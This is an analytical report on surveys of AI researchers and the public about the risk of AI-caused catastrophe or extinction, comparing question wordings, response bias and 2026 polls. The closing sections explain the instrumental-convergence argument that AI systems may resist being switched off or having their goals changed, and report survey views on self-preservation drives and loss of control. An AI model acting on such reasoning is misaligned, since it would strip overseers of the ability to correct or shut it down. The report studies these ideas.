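Grace worried that "extremely bad" was vague, so in 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 survey used three versions of these questions, and each respondent saw only one.

| What would cause the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
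|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it, yet the respondents asked about loss of control gave higher figures. When the same thing happened in 2022, Grace suspected it was due to chance, since different people had answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 survey had several times as many respondents, and the gap remained. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 3.2 points between the two means less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps people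 think a catastrophe is more likely when the question includes a mechanism that helps them picture it.

A second, larger inconsistency is that the direct question about AI advances produced a mean of 16.2%, against 9% for the worst of the five outcomes, though both questions concern much the same disaster. If anything, the direct question should have produced lower answers, because it also covers futures in which nobody builds high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less to give to each. The choice of question nearly doubled the mean, while the median stayed between 5% and 10%.

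The scale on which people answer may matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates, and answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues expect a smaller effect among AI researchers, who are used to numbers. They also note that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median probability of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%), though this may only be because worried people think about it more. An answer of 5% probably means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" rather than a measured probability.

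Other surveys from these years, several of them summarised by Grace and colleagues, found similar results with lower numbers. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and others asked 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar five-outcome question, and the 524 who replied gave the worst outcome a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 forecasting study, Karger and others asked for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, but only 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

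In 2022, Julian Michael and others asked researchers in computational linguistics, a field that works on language models, whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, 64% disagreed, which makes this the survey that best supports the idea that technical people dismiss catastrophe. But "plausible" is ambiguous, and someone who gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance could reasonably have disagreed. The respondents were also only about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent.

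### Loaded questions, funding and silence

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys say the questions suggest the idea of extinction to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that this framing promotes the idea, and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to that movement, funded the 2023 round.

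A group with a cause could bias a survey through its questions, its choice of people or its analysis. The questions let respondents express hope as easily as fear, and 68% rated good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so readers can check the results. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but it linked to the earlier rounds. One reader of Grace's 2023 post also complained that the 2022 form carried the logos of AI Impacts and of MIRI, an institute known for warning about AI. Respondents who recognised those names could have guessed that the survey would ask about AI risk.

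O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a deeper criticism in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They argue that by asking for a probability of extinction, AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and left them no room to frame the risk in another way. This is a good reason not to treat 5% as an estimate of the danger, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. The criticism matters much less for finding out how many researchers dismiss catastrophe, because that is a question about their opinions, well founded or not.

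Non-response is a harder problem. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation would have given the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, the 58% of respondents who gave it at least 5% would make up only 9% of the people invited. If all the non-respondents would have given it at least 5%, the share would be 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the replies alone cannot narrow the range. How well the 58% represents everyone invited depends on whether the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

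Grace and colleagues checked for response bias by looking up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, women 66% as likely, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. These gaps would distort the result if the underrepresented groups thought differently, but mostly they seem not to. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, seniority made little difference, and women differed only in tending to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample was not filled with enthusiasts for the subject.

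These comparisons cover researchers' careers and backgrounds but not their opinions. A researcher who finds the topic silly and ignores the survey may have the same job and publication record as a worried colleague who replies. Asked about the 17% response rate in 2022, Grace guessed that people concerned about the risk were very slightly more likely to answer, but knew of no easy way to check. The true share of AI researchers who dismiss the risk could well be higher than a quarter, but worry would be rare only if worried researchers had been far more likely to respond than others.

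### What worries researchers most

In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues let respondents name their own worry, to avoid suggesting catastrophe to them. They believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 they invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published AI papers. The 7.6% response rate they give counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, but only 5,318 finished it, about 5% of those invited. The team analysed 4,260 of these responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

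The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, or roughly 126 people's.

O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in an article for a wider audience. Its headline is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by the answer "Our survey suggests not".

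The result does not support that headline, because the UCL question asked only what worried researchers most about AI. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but was certain that AI would flood the world with false news, they might all name false news, and then nobody would name existential risk. If instead 3% were terrified of extinction and the other 97% thought it absurd, 3% would name it. A low figure therefore doesn't show whether most researchers take extinction seriously or dismiss it.

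The categories also split up the people who fear a catastrophe. "Alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, received 4.0%, and "disempowerment" received 1.0%. With existential risk added, the total is at most 8.4%, about as many as named misinformation. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic would probably count under malicious use, along with people who worry about ordinary crime. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

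The UCL survey measures which concerns researchers put first. Few put extinction first in 2024, which fits the complaint that talk of catastrophe crowds out more pressing harms. Half the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. The survey left AGI undefined, so respondents may have had different things in mind, but fear of catastrophe was more common among those who believed that very capable AI is coming.

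The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, because researchers can think misinformation is more urgent than extinction and still take extinction seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. The same respondents gave human extinction a median probability of 5% or 10%.

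### A panel of risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports much more alarming numbers, which are easy to misread. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

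The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and copying itself, and gave 16.6% to competition between developers or states. Even assuming practical safeguards were in place, they put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

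A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-wide damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it cost enough. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that different experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. The 21.5% estimate is therefore weak evidence of how likely AI is to kill very large numbers of people, and weaker evidence of how likely it is to cause extinction.

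The panel was also not a cross-section of AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues wanted people with expertise in these risks, and many of the panellists are co-authors of the paper. People who study a danger for a living are likely to have taken it seriously to begin with, though they may also know more about it. The study is useful evidence of what specialists think, but it cannot show how many AI researchers dismiss catastrophe.

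### Letters and resignations in 2026

Most of the probabilities of catastrophe attributed to AI researchers date from October 2023 or earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report published in early 2026 by the policy institute RAND, still treated the October 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey as the most recent large survey of experts. Respondents to that survey expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee wrote that AI was already "making frontier math breakthroughs". Anyone who dismissed catastrophe in 2023 because they thought powerful AI was decades away has since had reason to reconsider, but the old surveys can't show how many did.

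That remark comes from a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the frontier AI companies published on 28 July. The signatories wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported the number of signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

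The names include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Jordan's theory that the people who worry are young company staff who aren't really engineers doesn't fit them.

However, signing the statement doesn't show how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. The statement does not mention extinction, and someone who gave extinction a 1% chance could sign in good faith. The signatories gave widely varying reasons in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dawn Song of Meta was concerned about cyberattacks, and Laura Weidinger of Google about whether AI would serve the public interest. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know that others saw a possible need to coordinate. Signatories also select themselves,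 and nobody collected the names of employees who read the statement and thought it ridiculous. The letter shows that some people at the top of the industry are concerned about losing control, but not what share of the staff are.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September set off a second wave of statements, far more explicit about death and extinction than the first. Several chief executives then called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (14 September). These statements are poor evidence of how many researchers agree, since the most alarmed people have the most reason to speak and reporters have little reason to quote calm ones. Executives also have commercial and political motives, and China dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic".

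In October 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey, depending on the question, had already put the odds of catastrophe at 10% or more. Such estimates became news, and shocked people, when well-known figures publicly gave odds of 10% or 20%.

A recent survey suggests that opinion has since moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. If the two surveys used similar samples and questions, opinion has shifted a long way in three years.

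That is far from certain. The November figure comes only from the news report, and the original survey, with its sample, response rate and exact wording, has not been traced. Researchers might also want slower progress to protect jobs, without expecting a catastrophe. For now the figure suggests a change of mood, but it doesn't measure how many researchers still think catastrophe is science fiction.

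The table lists the evidence by date. The rows for 2019 and the first two studies of 2022 rely on the summaries by Grace and colleagues.

| When | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence | Median 5%; 3% of respondents gave 50% or more |
| 2019 | 524 of 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors | A similar question | Median 2% |
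| 2022 | 327 researchers in computational linguistics | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters and 74 experts of various kinds | Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
| June to August 2022 | 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors (17% response) | AI Impacts' 2016 question again | Median 5%; 25% gave zero; 48% gave 10% or more |
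| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15% response) | The same question | Median 5%; 38% gave 10% or more |
| October 2023 | 2,637 of the same authors, split among three wordings | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Medians of 5% or 10%; 41% to 51% gave 10% or more |
| June to July 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers (about 5% of those invited finished the survey) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk; 1.4% said nothing worried them |
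| Late 2025 | 272 experts on a Delphi panel | Chance of more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, self-selected | A request for tools to slow automated AI research | All signed |
| Reported in November 2026 | AI researchers; number not known | Views on the pace of frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping |

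## Do experts see AI as less dangerous than the public does?

Since December 2024, three research teams have published surveys that asked AI experts and the public the same questions. In all three, the experts were more hopeful about AI. Only one team, in Germany, reported asking whether AI would destroy humanity. The experts it surveyed thought this was far less likely than the public did, but they considered the outcome no less terrible.

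### AI on a list of hazards

For the Basel Risk Norms, Hussain and colleagues had people rate 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, but the ratings are a poor guide to how dangerous people think AI is. The researchers asked 1,506 people "How risky or safe is the following?" about a hundred items each, on a scale from −100 to 100, so about 150 people rated each item. Each item was only one or two words, such as "vaccination" or "artificial intelligence", so each person had to decide which kind of AI to rate. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that such short items leave out the context of a risk. They finished collecting answers on 10 October 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

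Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided much of this ambiguity by spelling out what AI would do. They wrote 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "creates many jobs" and "destroys humanity", and recruited 1,100 people representative of the German population. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it was "for you personally", how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. A fifth scale measured risk to society, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because the answers closely matched those on personal risk. They converted the other answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

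On average, the German public rated the scenarios as slightly more likely than not, fairly risky, not very useful and somewhat negative. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people rated the 71 scenarios, with weights of −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit. How likely a scenario seemed made no significant difference. The 96.4% is based on averages, which fit more neatly than individual people, but the fit was still close (82%) when the researchers compared people instead of scenarios.

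### How experts weigh risk and benefit

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. They contacted about 450 people through their own networks and addresses in journals and conference papers, and asked them to pass the survey on. They counted anyone who reported at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field as an expert. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while 51 said they were "well-informed" and 11 reported only basic knowledge.

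| Average over 71 scenarios (−100 to +100) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky for me personally | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more from AI, saw less risk in it and found it more useful. Brauner and colleagues also fitted equations that predict how positively a person rates AI overall from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit:

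public: overall rating = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: overall rating = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public weighted risk about half as heavily as benefit, and the experts about a third as heavily. A risk rating 20 points higher predicts an overall rating about 7 points lower among the public and about 4 points lower among experts. The gap between the two risk weights is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

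Experts rated AI more favourably than the public did because they saw less risk and more benefit. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit ratings into the public's equation gives −3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3, or about 0.2, which is slightly more positive than the experts' actual rating of −4.0. The different weights the two groups gave to risk and benefit therefore contributed nothing to the gap.

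The affect heuristic, judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling, also fits the public better than the experts. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, but the correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). If the experts were calm mainly because they were enthusiastic about AI, their correlation should be at least as strong as the public's. Experts seem more likely to have judged risk and benefit separately.

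The experts were also more often male (about 78%, against 48% of the public) and younger (a median age of 36.5, against 51). Earlier comparisons of experts and lay people had the same weakness, and Brauner and colleagues did not adjust for these differences when they compared the groups.

### Americans and other Europeans

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a larger comparison. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences whose work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the group was not limited to people who build AI. McClain and colleagues warn that the answers represent only the experts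 who replied.

Among these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. But the gap often disappeared when Pew asked about particular problems. Pew found that 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate information, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The two groups disagreed most about jobs, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts.

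The gap between experts and the public can't be due only to the number of men among the experts. Pew found that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect. Men in the general public were more hopeful than women, but only 22% of them expected a positive effect, a smaller share than among female experts.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public in 2025. Most lived in Europe. The practitioners classified themselves as such, and had to rate both their general and technical knowledge of AI at three or more out of five. About 46% of practitioners thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 83% of the public. For the longer term, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public gave a negative answer. These practitioners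 were much gloomier than Pew's experts, perhaps because of the later date, the different country or recruitment through university email lists, social media and industry contacts.

About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents, or roughly 64 people, worked in parts of the technology industry other than AI. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate difference. People who worked on AI were much more hopeful than the public.

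### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The American public has been saying for months that AI is moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
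| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
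| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, but 55% of respondents wanted to stop or slow down in the CBS News poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a delay until someone had checked their safety, which is easier to support than a delay for no stated reason. The different wording also means that the rise from 59% in January to 71% in October is not a reliable measure of how far opinion moved.

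People can want AI to slow down without fearing extinction. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

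Other pollsters asked about catastrophe directly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults from September. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small chance or none. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned that month about a potential threat to human survival. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reports that, in the network's own September poll, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

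Landymore's headline claims too much, because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while thinking that it probably won't. In the Politico poll, only 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development, so at least one American in six saw a moderate or greater chance of destruction and did not endorse a pause. Some may have thought a pause would fail, or would only help China. For others, the opinion may have had little effect on what else they thought or did. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

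Opinions about AI risk are also less stable than a single poll suggests. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Liberals may have learned something that conservatives ignored from the same advances and incidents. But by then the pace of AI was a partisan issue, with the Trump administration rejecting a slowdown, and people may have been following their political side.

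Part of the worry that polls measure may have little to do with AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 of Pew's respondents from 2024 into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. They labeled 29.1% of them "Extreme Alarm". The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads. Rafe and colleagues think worldviews shape how people see hazards of every kind. A simpler possibility is that some people choose the strongest answer to any poll question.

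### Why would anyone dismiss a hazard like this?

The psychometric model predicts that people will be alarmed about an AI catastrophe because it would be new, fatal, uncontrollable and imposed on everyone. Rafe and colleagues make the same prediction about AI in general, because people find it novel and hard to control. The American public's answers in 2026 roughly fit the prediction, but many AI experts are not alarmed.

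The calm experts may have been rating the AI they use rather than an imagined disaster, and most of the questionnaires allowed this. Hussain and colleagues showed people only the words "artificial intelligence". Pew asked about AI in daily life and its effect on the country, and Loakman and Lin asked about its effect on society. An expert thinking of medical scans and coding assistants would have answered all of these questions properly, and might still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The experts' optimism in these surveys is therefore no evidence that they dismiss catastrophe.

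That explanation doesn't work for the German study, because Brauner and colleagues named the disaster. These are the answers to some of their scenarios, on the same scale from −100 to +100.

| In ten years, AI... | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Risky: experts | Risky: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |
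| independently writes scientific articles | 18.5 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 33.6 |
| can recreate itself | 12.0 | 21.2 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one, and an average of so few answers could easily be off by 10 or 15 points. The 12-point gap between experts and the public in the perceived risk of AI destroying humanity may therefore be chance, but the 56-point gap in how likely it seemed is too large to be.

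The experts thought the destruction of humanity would be worse than the public did. Asked how positive it would be if it happened, they rated it −80.8, while the public rated it −43.4. Yet they gave it a lower risk score than AI that writes scientific articles. They are unlikely to have thought those articles would be worse than extinction, so the low score probably means they did not expect extinction to happen. The risk scores could reflect likelihood because Brauner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a scenario had come true only when rating how positive it was.

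The psychometric model explains part of why experts see AI as less dangerous than the public does. Its rating method was developed in 1978 using hazards that already existed, such as handguns and bicycles, so nobody had to decide whether a hazard was real before rating it. Dread may predict how alarming people find a hazard once they believe in it, but people who don't expect the hazard to arrive have no reason to dread it. In that case the experts' calm depends on their judgement of probability, which the model does not explain.

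The public's answers to this item are hard to take literally. People rated the destruction of humanity −29.4 for usefulness, well above the lowest possible score, so quite a few must have chosen an answer near the middle of the scale or even on the useful side. Some may have answered carelessly or rated their general feeling about AI. Such answers pull an average towards zero, which would make the public seem to think extinction more likely than it did, so the true gap between experts and the public may be smaller than 56 points.

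The experts' score is also consistent with real concern. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5%, the typical answer in the AI Impacts surveys, would probably have chosen one of the lowest answers on the six-point scale, and so would someone who thought extinction impossible. An expert who expected a catastrophe in 30 years would probably have chosen a low answer too, because the question covered only the next ten. The study dates from 2024 at the latest, and none of the 2026 polls compared experts with the public.

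The experts generally expected people to do harm with AI, but doubted that AI would do harm by itself. They were more certain than the public that criminals would misuse AI and that it would favour some groups of people over others, and they considered both very risky. They were more doubtful than the public that AI would escape human control, see humans as a threat or destroy them. The pattern has exceptions, since the experts also doubted that AI would make people lonely, and they rated AI that can recreate itself as slightly likely and very risky.

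## Does working with AI make a catastrophe harder to believe?

The evidence doesn't show that working with AI generally makes a catastrophe harder to believe. Familiarity and a feeling of control could have that effect, since Army pilots who felt more in control of lightning strikes rated them as less risky, and specialists in nuclear waste rated the hazards of their own industry as low. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median probability of extinction. Staff of the frontier AI companies, who know the newest systems best, now include some of the most alarmed people in the field.

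"Working with AI" can mean using or building publicly available products, testing unreleased models, or studying arguments about how advanced AI could go wrong. A programmer may know coding assistants thoroughly without having read about how people could lose control of AI. People with these kinds of experience seem to view the risk differently from one another.

### What 111 experts believed

Field designed the 2025 survey of 111 experts to find out why they disagree. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. One in ten replied. Of these, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

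Field based the questions on transcripts of 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

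| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
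| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

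Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, rounded, and every average for people in industry is a multiple of 1/14, so it seems that only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered these questions.

If building AI makes it seem safe, people in industry should be the calmest about it. They were more inclined than academics to see future AI as a tool and to think the risks are overstated, but less inclined to think that AGI is far away or that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. With 14 people, all of these differences could be due to chance.

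### The tool view and the agent view

Field noticed that answers tended to group into two views. Someone with the tool view expects future AI to be software without goals of its own, trusts people to switch it off if it misbehaves, and thinks catastrophic risks are overstated. Someone with the agent view expects advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thinks technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The UCL survey respondent who compared AI to a washing machine held a clear version of the tool view.

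In Field's data, people who leaned towards the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms. People who leaned towards the agent view were more likely to be safety researchers.

Field's diagram of these links connects two beliefs only if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, but Field did not report the correlations. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The diagram also groups beliefs rather than people, and many experts must combine the two views. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both.

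Respondents who were more enthusiastic about AGI were also more confident that it could be controlled. Those who wanted people to build it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated it 1.8. This fits the idea that hazards seem smaller to people who feel in control of them. However, thinking AI is controllable is also a good reason to want it sooner, and wanting it may make people more willing to believe it is controllable.

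Knowledge of current systems can support the tool view. One respondent wrote that today's language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the main misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. The two could agree about every AI system that existed at the time and still disagree about catastrophe, because the first was describing current language models and the second had more than language models in mind.

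### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument for the agent view is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Suppose one AI system's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to cut a city's electricity bill. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, so both have a reason to stay on. Both would do better with more computing power and money. Both also have a reason to stop people from changing their goals, since a system with a new goal would no longer pursue the old one.

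The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead to reach a goal, understands that people can switch it off, and has some way to stop them. Someone who sees AI as a tool denies that future AI will have goals of its own, and someone who trusts the off switch denies that AI could stop people from using it. Both could understand the argument and still reject it.

Most of Field's respondents did not know the term well. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of it, but according to the results section, 21% knew it well or fairly well. In the results table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The table is the better guide because it follows the answers respondents could choose. The remaining 16% must have known a little about the term, so at least 37% had heard of it.

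Respondents' familiarity with other safety terms varied. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests. More, 58%, had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. But respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of ordinary machine learning, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model.

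People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14% believed something close to its conclusion without really knowing the term.

### Does ignorance cause calm?

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and almost zero.

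Field also found that 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, 29% believed that future AI will be a tool, compared with 41% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

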